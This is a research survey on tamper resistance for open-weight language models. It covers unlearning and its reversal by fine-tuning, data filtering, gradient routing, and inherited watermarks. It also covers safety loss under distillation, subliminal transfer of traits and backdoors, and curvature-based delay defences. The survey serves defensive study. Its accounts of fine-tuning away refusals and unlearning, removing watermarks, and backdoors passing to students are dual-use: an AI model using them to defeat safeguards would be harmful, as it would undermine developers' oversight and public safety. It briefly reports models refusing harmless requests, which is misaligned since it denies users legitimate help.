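Suppose two models both score 25%, no better than guessing, on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test. The first was never trained on the subject, while the second learned it but was later trained in a way that keeps it from using that knowledge. They should respond differently to fine-tuning. If someone trains both on 100 questions and tests them on 200 others, the first model can pick up only the facts in those 100 questions and some skill at taking the test. The second may improve far more, because the training only has to restore access to facts that its weights still store.

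Relearning speed is easiest to interpret next to a control, meaning a similar model that never had the material in its training data. If $\tau$ is the number of steps a model needs to reach a chosen score, the useful quantity is

$$r = \frac{\tau_{\text{unlearned}}}{\tau_{\text{control}}}$$

A ratio near 1 suggests that the model kept no more of the knowledge after unlearning than if it had never been taught the subject, while a ratio of 0.05 suggests that it kept most of it. Slow relearning is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than fast relearning is that it remains, because a defence can also delay relearning by destabilising training, as TAR may do.

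### How RMU and ELM work

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) comes from Li and colleagues, who also made the WMDP test. It changes the model's hidden states at a chosen layer by minimising

$$\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}})\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets its length, and $h_0$ is the hidden state of the original model. The first term pushes the hidden state towards a meaningless vector on text about the dangerous subject, so the later layers receive little usable information. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the hidden state close to $h_0$ on other text.

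ELM (erasure of language memory), by Gandikota and colleagues, targets the text a model produces. It uses the model itself to assess whether a text sounds like it was written by an expert on the subject or by someone who knows nothing about it. It then trains a small LoRA update so that, on the dangerous subject, the model is more likely to produce text that it rates as uninformed.

Neither objective measures whether the facts are still in the weights. RMU can succeed by disrupting the activations the model uses to retrieve them, and a model that imitates a novice may still contain the expert's answer. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found signs that knowledge remained after RMU when they fine-tuned models on medical papers. The RMU model started with a much higher loss than models that had never seen medical text, but its loss dropped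 steeply almost at once, while theirs fell gradually.

### How quickly the knowledge returns

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured relearning in models that other groups had published. They fine-tuned each model on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions, six per step, and tested it on 255 others. A run ended when accuracy passed 60%, when the model's perplexity doubled, or after 510 steps (three passes through the questions). The table shows the average number of steps to reach 60% accuracy at two learning rates. All the models except the filtered one are versions of Llama 3 or 3.1 with eight billion weights.

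| Model | Accuracy at the start | Steps at 0.00001 | Steps at 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, nothing removed | 48% | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 23 | 20 |
| Circuit breakers | 25% | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 26% | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered training data | 41% | not reached in 510 | 126 |

At the lower rate, the ELM model went from 20% to 62% after seeing about 140 questions. Those questions can't contain the answers to 255 different ones, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. The comparison with the untouched Llama model points the same way. The ELM model started 28 points lower but took only three steps longer to reach 60%. (The counts suggest that Rosati and colleagues tested every ten steps, so a gap of three is within the precision of the measurement.)

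TAR lasted longer than the other Llama versions in the table, but its result depended heavily on the learning rate. It was still at 31% after 510 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, which looks like a complete success, but it reached 60% after 126 steps when the rate was 0.000005.

The same paper allows a rough comparison with refusals. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary Llama model on harmful answers, again six per step. It took 63 steps at the lower learning rate and 40 at the higher one before a classifier rated 60% of the model's answers harmful. A 60% harmfulness rate is not equivalent to 60% accuracy, but by this count, unlearned knowledge came back at least as fast as refusals disappeared.

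### Deep Ignorance: models that never read the papers

O'Brien and colleagues built the control that most unlearning studies lack. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were web text, and the last 50 billion, used in a later phase, included more scientific papers and more questions with answers. They trained one model on all the data and removed documents about potentially dangerous biology before training the others.

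The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on the relevant subjects. A term stayed on the list only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in those papers rather than in papers on general biology. A program then flagged every document that contained two or more of the terms. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the later phase. The weak filter did the same in the first phase, but in the later phase it used a small classifier to remove only the flagged documents classified as relevant, which were 4.96% of the documents in that phase. Even the version that required the most computation, which used the classifier in both phases, added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

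The table shows the models' scores before any fine-tuning. The general average covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio without guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio with the options never shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| General average | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

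The strong filter brought accuracy down to chance when the models couldn't compare the options. It also lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the general average by half a point. The weak filter's apparent gain in general ability is probably luck, because it comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

The unfiltered model didn't know much of this biology either. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it reached about 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and it scored just 8 to 12 points higher than the strongly filtered model on the stricter versions. Their results on tamper resistance concern how hard it is to close that fairly small gap.

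O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 24,453 papers about the missing subjects. The longest runs lasted 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this better than unfiltered models with circuit breakers, and the researchers reported an improvement over existing defences of more than a factor of ten.

Filtering also held up under harmless fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia text in the same way, the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change, while circuit breakers quickly stopped working. Refusals are far more fragile, and Guo and colleagues removed most of Llama's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples.

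Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it more resistant to attacks that don't change the weights, such as prompts that include worked examples and direct manipulation of the model's internal activity. They improved its resistance to fine-tuning only slightly, if at all.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the filtered models false biology, hoping that wrong facts would be harder to replace than missing ones. They had a language model rewrite the papers to include errors and mixed these versions into the later phase of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone. It often raised the models' scores, possibly because the false papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

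### Why the two papers give different impressions

O'Brien and colleagues report resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but Rosati and colleagues brought the strongly filtered model to 60% in 126 steps. Both results can be right, because the two groups trained the model on different material and measured different things.

A paper on virology teaches virology. A set of test questions also teaches how to do well on the test, and WMDP-Bio rewards that skill, with 405 guessable questions out of 1,273. Suppose the filtered model learned to spot all those shortcuts and gained no biology at all. It would get 100% on the 405 questions and its original 35% on the rest:

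$$\frac{405 \times 1 + 868 \times 0.35}{1273} \approx 0.56$$

That is close to the 60% at which Rosati and colleagues stopped. Nobody has shown that the model did this, but retesting it without the guessable questions would settle the matter. General practice with multiple-choice questions is a less likely explanation, because when O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 questions from other subjects, both gained only about two points on the stricter version of WMDP-Bio.

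The base models also differ. The unlearned models were built from Llama, which was trained on far more text than the filtered model's 550 billion tokens. Rosati and colleagues note that even the unfiltered version of the Deep Ignorance model learns effectively only at learning rates of 0.00001 and above. The filtered model was trained at the lowest of those rates, so its failure to reach 60% in 510 steps may have little to do with filtering.

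At the higher rate, which gives a fairer comparison, the filtered model lasted about twice as long as TAR and five to six times as long as RMU and ELM. It is uncertain how much of this advantage comes from filtering, because the table doesn't include the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model. If that model also needed, say, 80 steps to reach 60%, most of the delay would come from the base model. A fair test would apply RMU and ELM to the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model and fine-tune all the versions on the same papers and questions.

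### Does filtering hold up as models grow?

A controlled test of filtering needs at least two models trained from scratch, so most tests use small models. Casper and colleagues list gpt-oss, a larger model with up to 120 billion weights, as a case where filtering proved ineffective. They add that developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't tell whether filtering itself failed or only the developer's version of it.

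Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to compare removing whole documents from the training data with removing single tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In the strictest version of token removal, a classifier marks the medical tokens in a document and a placeholder replaces them. The model gets no training signal at those positions but still trains on the rest of the document.

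The effect was measured as wasted computing power. If a filtered model trained with compute $C$ predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with compute $C'$, the slowdown is $C/C'$. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. Both figures grew with model size because larger unfiltered models learned more medicine.

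The methods differed less on relearning. Bringing the 1.8-billion-weight models back to the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers took the least fine-tuning with RMU, 1.5 times as many tokens with document filtering, and 13 times as many with token removal. Filtering removed more from larger models, but for every method, the fine-tuning needed to undo it shrank relative to pretraining compute as models grew.

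In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi found an even smaller benefit from document filtering. They also tested medical knowledge, and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model with about one billion weights then had to be trained on to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
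| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression is Glarou and Jaggi's own addition. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that raises its loss on some of the removed medical documents. At the end of the longest fine-tuning run, this model still did worse on medical questions than the one with filtering alone. Its advantage over filtering also grew with model size, from 3 times as many tokens at 113 million weights to 20 times at one billion. Suppression barely changed the loss on general text, whereas applying the same method to a finished model tends to damage its general abilities. Performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, suffered more.

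Two million tokens is still very little. Fine-tuning on that much text takes minutes, and the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance are about 150 times as many.

### Filtering viral proteins

Biological models are a more direct test because developers already filter their training data as a safeguard. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The developers of one such model, ESM3-open, left many viral proteins out of its training data.

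In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in their training data. Filtering made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins unchanged. Most of the decline was in retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models had learned best.

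Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance in every model. For the largest, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues emphasise that the cost rises with model size, but this is partly because larger models need more computation per token. The amount of data required may have stopped growing. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the model with 650 million weights needed about 1.1 billion tokens to recover, and the largest needed between 0.8 and 1.3 billion.

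Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning run like those in Deep Ignorance costs about $50, assuming the attacker already has the right text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be the harder part, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to collect. Viral protein sequences are much easier to get because they are in public databases.

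### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering depends on finding the dangerous documents, and no classifier finds them all. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer trains on the dangerous material but steers what the model learns from it into a small set of weights, then deletes those weights before release.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It splits the weights into a dedicated part $\theta_d$ and the rest $\theta_r$. When a training example carries the label "dangerous", only the dedicated part changes:

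$$\theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_d} L, \qquad \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r$$

On some of the harmless examples, the model runs with $\theta_d$ set to zero, so it learns to work without those weights. All other text, including any dangerous examples the classifier missed, updates the whole model as usual. After training, the developer permanently sets $\theta_d$ to zero.

The method tolerates missed examples because once the dedicated weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also produces its strongest gradients there, which reinforces the split. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. With the dedicated weights deleted, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that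 had seen about one million tokens of it. Plain filtering would have left all 144 million unlabelled tokens in the training data. Less Spanish knowledge leaked into the remaining weights in larger models, though the largest in this test had only 64 million weights.

They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology. To measure relearning, they fine-tuned it on a mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on all the articles.

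| Method | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

By this measure, SGTM and strict filtering are equally tamper-resistant. For the same loss of biology knowledge, SGTM keeps more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, but it takes about 5% more computing power to reach the same general ability. It also produces two models from one training run, so a developer could offer the complete version to trusted researchers and publish only the one without the biology knowledge.

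The strictly filtered model in the Wikipedia experiment had to learn biology almost from the beginning. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million, and the model needed 92 million tokens, two thirds as many, to relearn it. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens, the length of perhaps 15 papers and far too little to teach medicine. That model had trained on educational web pages and was tested on predicting scientific papers, so much of its quick progress probably came from learning how papers are written. Shilov and colleagues tested their model on the same kind of articles it already knew, so most of its progress had to come from learning biology.

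### What filtering cannot do

A model trained without dangerous information can still use it if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and models trained on filtered data answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. Circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with the supplied text. A model with a search tool can find such passages by itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search, so the model may add little. It could still help someone who can find a paper but not understand it.

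Dangerous and useful knowledge also overlap. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the term list in Deep Ignorance caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A developer who uses the list alone therefore discards many harmless biology documents. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics within a field. They consider it an open question whether filtering can help in cybersecurity, where finding a weakness to fix takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit.

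Filtering also does not reliably prevent harmful behaviour that requires no special knowledge. Whether a model insults people or helps with a crime depends on its dispositions, and the words involved are common in ordinary text. O'Brien and colleagues tested two of another group's chat models, each with 1.7 billion weights, one of which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the other. It was also much easier to mislead with prompts containing examples of harmful answers, possibly because a model that has rarely seen harmful text is worse at recognising it.

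A developer can still train a filtered model to refuse questions on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford taught their models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. After this refusal training, the model whose original training data had medical tokens removed declined about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered one, and it rarely declined other requests. They suggest that this model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The model whose data had whole medical documents removed declined other requests almost as often as medical ones.

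## What carries over when a new model is distilled from the old one?

Quantization, merging and fine-tuning all start from the weights that carry a property, whereas a distilled student starts with its own weights, which are either random or taken from an existing model. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026), a paper on marking classifiers, explains that a mark can prove ownership of a student only if it is in the outputs that the student imitates. A student that trains on ordinary inputs doesn't reproduce a mark in the teacher's weights or a planted response to a secret input.

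The same reasoning applies to safeguards. The distillation loss adds up the differences between teacher and student over the training texts, so the student copies a habit that affects every text. A habit that appears only in reply to requests outside the training set adds nothing to the loss.

### Watermarked text leaves a trace in the student

A watermark in a teacher model's text can leave a detectable trace in a student trained on that text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B-Chat write 100,000 instructions and answers with the KGW watermark, then trained Llama-1-7B on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. They called the marked text "radioactive" because it left this trace.

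Running the watermark detector on the student's texts works poorly. In this experiment the green list depended on the previous two tokens, and the student could learn a list only if that pair occurred in its training data. Sander and colleagues therefore tested the student in contexts where it could have learned from the teacher's marked text. With access to the weights, they fed marked text into the student and checked whether its predicted next tokens were green. Through an API (a service that returns only text), they scored only tokens that followed pairs found in the teacher's marked text. They counted each combination of tokens only once and, in the API test, skipped pairs that already appeared in the marked prompt. When they included those pairs, the API test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰ even for models that had never been trained on marked text.

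The table shows what share of the training text had to carry the watermark for a p-value below 10⁻⁵.

| Access to the student | Tester knows the training texts | Tester doesn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% | 5% |
| API only | 1% | 10% |

The right-hand column is more realistic, since someone who copies a model can spread the requests over many accounts.

The trace weakens quickly when the watermark depends on more preceding tokens. With API access and only watermarked training text, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ for one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ for two and 0.04 for four. Llama's 32,000 tokens give 32,000 possible lists with one preceding token and about a billion with two, so the student sees each list far less often. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with 200,000 answers from a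 different teacher. KGW's trace was still obvious with two preceding tokens but undetectable with three, even in a million tokens of the student's text. The trace of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, was undetectable with two.

That result has become more relevant since August 2026, when Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced a version of SynthID-Text for future Claude models. The watermark uses a secret key and a few of the preceding words to choose among suitable next words. Anthropic adopted it to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated text, and the announcement does not present it as a defence against distillation.

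### Better detectors, and what weakens the trace

Better detectors can find watermark traces that a count of favoured tokens misses. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) collect a suspect model's answers and compute how a separate probe model's weights would have to change to make those answers more likely. They do the same for teacher texts written with the true key and with 999 decoy keys, then remove the directions of change that unmarked models have in common. If the suspect's direction matches the true key's direction better than any decoy's, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

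The main test of the method covered 1,200 students from 24 base models, each trained on about 1,900 solutions to math problems. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the method detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on one preceding token, compared with 29% for the 2024 detector. With three preceding tokens, the figures were 45% and 1.3%. In a smaller test with SynthID-Text and three tokens, the method detected 96% of students at a false positive rate of 1%.

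The share of watermarked text needed to detect distillation depends on the watermark and the amount of training data. Chang and colleagues' detector did no better than chance when at most 10% of the solutions were watermarked, but it caught over 90% of student models when 75% were. Sander and colleagues needed only 10% through an API, but under easier conditions. Their watermark made green tokens about 20 times as likely relative to red ones, and their student trained on 14 million tokens. Chang and colleagues used a watermark that leaves the average token probabilities unchanged, and they trained on far less text.

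The trace also shows up mainly when the student is asked about the subject of the distilled texts. With one preceding token and a false positive rate of 1%, Chang and colleagues detected every student when they asked about similar mathematics, but only 5% when they asked about code and 1% in general chat. To find the trace, a company therefore has to guess which subject the copier used its model for.

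Someone who trains a model on watermarked text is unlikely to notice the watermark. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on a larger model's solutions. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 64.5% to 75.5% with unmarked solutions and to between 75.2% and 79.9% with three kinds of watermark.

Later changes to the student affect an inherited watermark much as they affect one built in directly. In Chang and colleagues' tests, 8-bit quantization and light pruning lowered detection by at most three percentage points, and every student remained detectable after further reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on clean text reduced detection far more. At a false positive rate of 5%, with one preceding token, the detector caught only 3% of students after they had trained on general reasoning and 33% after multilingual mathematics.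 A tester with the weights and the original training texts could still catch 92% and 99%, respectively, so much of the watermark remained in the weights even when it was hard to detect in the answers. An inherited watermark is weak protection against someone who tries to remove it, since Pan and colleagues could eliminate such watermarks without losing what the student had learned.

A company can also choose a watermark that students learn more readily. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a small proxy model in place of the unknown student. KGW raises the logits of all green tokens equally, whereas this method changes the logit of token $t$ by

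$$\lambda\, q_t\,(g_t - L)$$

where $q_t$ is the proxy's probability for the token, $g_t$ is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones, $L$ is the total probability of the green tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The change is therefore concentrated on tokens a student is likely to use. At equal teacher accuracy on GSM8K, the p-value improved from 0.09 to 0.01. According to *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a mark can even pass to a student that receives no text from the teacher, only scores for its own answers.

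### Students of safe teachers are not reliably safe

A company that wants a cheap model for mathematics collects problems and the teacher's solutions. The collection contains no harmful requests, so the teacher never refuses, and nothing in the loss rewards the student for refusing. Any tendency to refuse comes from the model the student started as, and the new training may weaken it. If the student started as a pretrained model without safety training, it will refuse almost nothing.

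The best-known examples are the small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that reasons in writing before it answers. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six of them with their undistilled counterparts. The distilled models refused risky questions significantly less often and gave fewer responsible replies, especially on discrimination. But most also gave fewer harmful answers, except the versions of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, which gave more. Harm rates across the six ranged from 0% to 18% before distillation and from 0% to 8% after. A model that refuses less often does not necessarily give more harmful answers, so testers need to measure both.

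R1 may not have had much safety to pass on. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) cites a test in which it blocked none of 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the model as about as safe as other leading models on most benchmarks, but confirms a large gap on HarmBench, which it attributes partly to questions about intellectual property. The report advises developers to add external risk controls.

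Other behaviours shift in different directions. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. With harmless prompts, the distilled models gave stereotyped answers 10.5% of the time and the ordinary ones 4.9%. In one privacy test, however, the distilled models leaked information in 5% of cases and the ordinary ones in 22%. The distilled models also refused too many harmless questions in an ethics test.

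The obvious remedy is to add harmful requests and the teacher's safe answers to the training set, but the answers need careful selection. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that jailbreaks succeeded more often against all three small models trained this way. When the training set contained only simple refusals, the success rate fell by 1.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.7 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but still rose by 7 for Gemma-2-2B. All three models also got worse at mathematics.

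Unsafe behavior may carry over partly through the reasoning a teacher model writes before its answer. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a teacher's reasoning about harmful requests may include harmful details or waver over whether to comply. Students trained on this reasoning can pick up these habits, and the paper identifies wavering as a key cause of their unsafe answers.

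Safety can pass from teacher to student with the right training data. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a model distilled from R1 became 25.3% safer after training on safety data written by Qwen3-8B, but its reasoning got worse. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, and the student became safer without adopting this excessive caution.

*Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) proposes a theory in which a student's safety depends more on how differently the teacher treats different kinds of request than on how accurate the teacher is. That fits the mathematics case, where the student sees only one kind of request. The SafeSteer student is harder to explain, because a teacher that refuses everything treats all requests alike. A likely explanation is that this student started from a model that already answered harmless requests, so it only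 had to learn when to refuse.

### A fresh student leaves hidden knowledge behind

Distillation is useful for unlearning because the student copies only the teacher's outputs. An unlearned model usually still stores the knowledge it no longer shows. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student would inherit its behaviour without the stored knowledge.

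In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, treating Korean as the knowledge to remove, and trained a comparison model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities until the two behaved almost identically in both languages. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, a student that started from random weights and was trained to match the same probabilities, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three models behaved alike before the fine-tuning, so testing their answers would not have revealed which one still stored Korean.

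A developer doesn't normally have a comparison model that never saw the material, so the practical procedure uses an unlearned model as the teacher:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the finished model. This needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.
2. Create a student with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Train the student to match the unlearned model's probabilities on unlabelled pretraining text.

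The unlabelled text still contains Korean, but the student learns from the unlearned teacher's predictions instead of the words that actually come next, and those predictions are uninformative for Korean. The developer therefore doesn't have to find every Korean document, as data filtering would require.

Lee and colleagues tried to restore the removed abilities with 500 steps of fine-tuning at several learning rates and reported the worst case. The distilled students relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models, and some were nearly as slow as models trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In a test that removed multiplication and division, one method left 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on the removed operations. RMU left 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from that model resisted relearning less.

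Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. The student then trains until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the abilities to be kept. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computing power.

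The evidence for realistic models is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, which multiplies every weight by 0.75. The model then resisted seven kinds of relearning on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP better than it did with unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.9% lower on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its pretraining.

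These gains depend on the student's starting weights. If someone distills an unlearned model into an ordinary Llama model, the student may retain the knowledge already in Llama's weights.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher model's outputs can also carry properties that no reader would notice. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a teacher to love cats and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers, fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining lists, and asked this student for its favourite animal. The student often named cats. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), which used a million such lists,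 a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

A simplified calculation shows why shared starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change $\Delta$. On any text, their outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent, its first step is $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

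$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^{\top}J\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change in weights, $\Delta$, whatever the text is about. Imitating the teacher's numbers can therefore also move the student towards the teacher's preference for cats. The argument does not hold for a student with unrelated weights, because adding $\Delta$ to them would not have the same effect.

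Transfer between different models is still possible. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small models with known training histories. They trained some students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and control students on numbers from teachers without that preference. They then counted how many of the first group favoured the animal more than every control did. The last column shows the median gain, among the students that did, in the probability of naming the animal.

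| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median gain in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A student model can pick up a teacher's traits without starting from the same weights, but the effect is usually tiny. Larger models show the same pattern. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* used far more data than usual and got a Llama student to name cats in a few percent of its answers.

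When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of this transfer may be visible in the probabilities, which can favour words about bears even when the text never mentions them. In one pair of models of different sizes, almost none of the preference passed once the loss ignored animal names.

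Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their tests it disappeared with full fine-tuning and depended on the instructions given to the model. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the standard instructions used in its training, and in 13% without them. But Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning in a small model, so LoRA is not required.

The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters answered everyday instructions, and a student with the same base model, trained on those answers, improved at counting letters by 16.8 points. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, did not improve. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that backdoors, meaning planted responses to a secret trigger, can also pass to students this way. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait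 Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes acquire a trait that only resembles the teacher's. A developer who screens the training texts, or tests the student only for the teacher's known faults, could miss these effects.

Subliminal learning might also limit the versions of UNDO that use less compute. A lightly damaged student still shares most of its weights with the unlearned teacher, so imitation could pull it back towards the knowledge still stored in the teacher. But the shared weights alone could explain why such students relearn faster, and the published experiments don't separate the two causes.

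### What a student would inherit

Suppose an open-weight model writes watermarked text, refuses harmful requests and was never trained on dangerous biology. Someone then uses this teacher model's solutions to math problems to train a student model from another family. The student's math will probably carry a trace of the watermark if most of the training solutions are watermarked and the watermarking rule depends on only a few preceding tokens. The student will refuse harmful requests only to the extent that its own earlier safety training survives. It will keep any knowledge of dangerous biology it already had, because training on math solutions doesn't remove it. It will pick up any hidden preference of the teacher weakly or not at all.

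The student's starting weights affect what carries over. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher's base model is much more likely to pick up the teacher's hidden traits, including unwanted ones. A student that starts from random weights won't learn dangerous biology if its training data contains none, but it also won't learn to refuse harmful requests unless the developer adds examples of them, with good answers, to that data.

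## Is there a limit on what any method can achieve?

Outside testers have not yet found a tamper-resistant model that withstands a determined attacker, but tests can't rule out a better method. Some researchers have therefore looked for proofs, though none yet covers every possible method. They have proved that an attacker who understands one broad kind of defence can undo it with moderate effort, and that a watermark can be hard to remove for someone who knows little about what makes text good.

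### Defence as delay

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues treat defences against harmful fine-tuning as attempts to slow it down. A developer can't stop people from training weights they have downloaded, but may be able to make that training take more steps than their compute budgets allow.

Rosati and colleagues reject the idea of surrounding the released weights with points where the gradient vanishes although the loss is still high, because such points are rare in large networks and hard to find. Moving the weights further from those the attacker wants also does little, since a pretrained model is already close to weights that suit most new tasks. The developer's remaining option is to increase curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, the loss resembles a narrow valley with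 steep sides, and a long training step lands higher up on the opposite side. If the highest curvature is $L$, learning rates above $2/L$ can make training diverge.

The paper connects curvature to training time with a standard result about gradient descent:

$$k = \frac{(L \times \lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert)^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the released model, $\theta_*$ is a point where the gradient is zero, and training counts as finished once the gradient is no larger than $\epsilon$. Doubling $L$ quadruples $k$.

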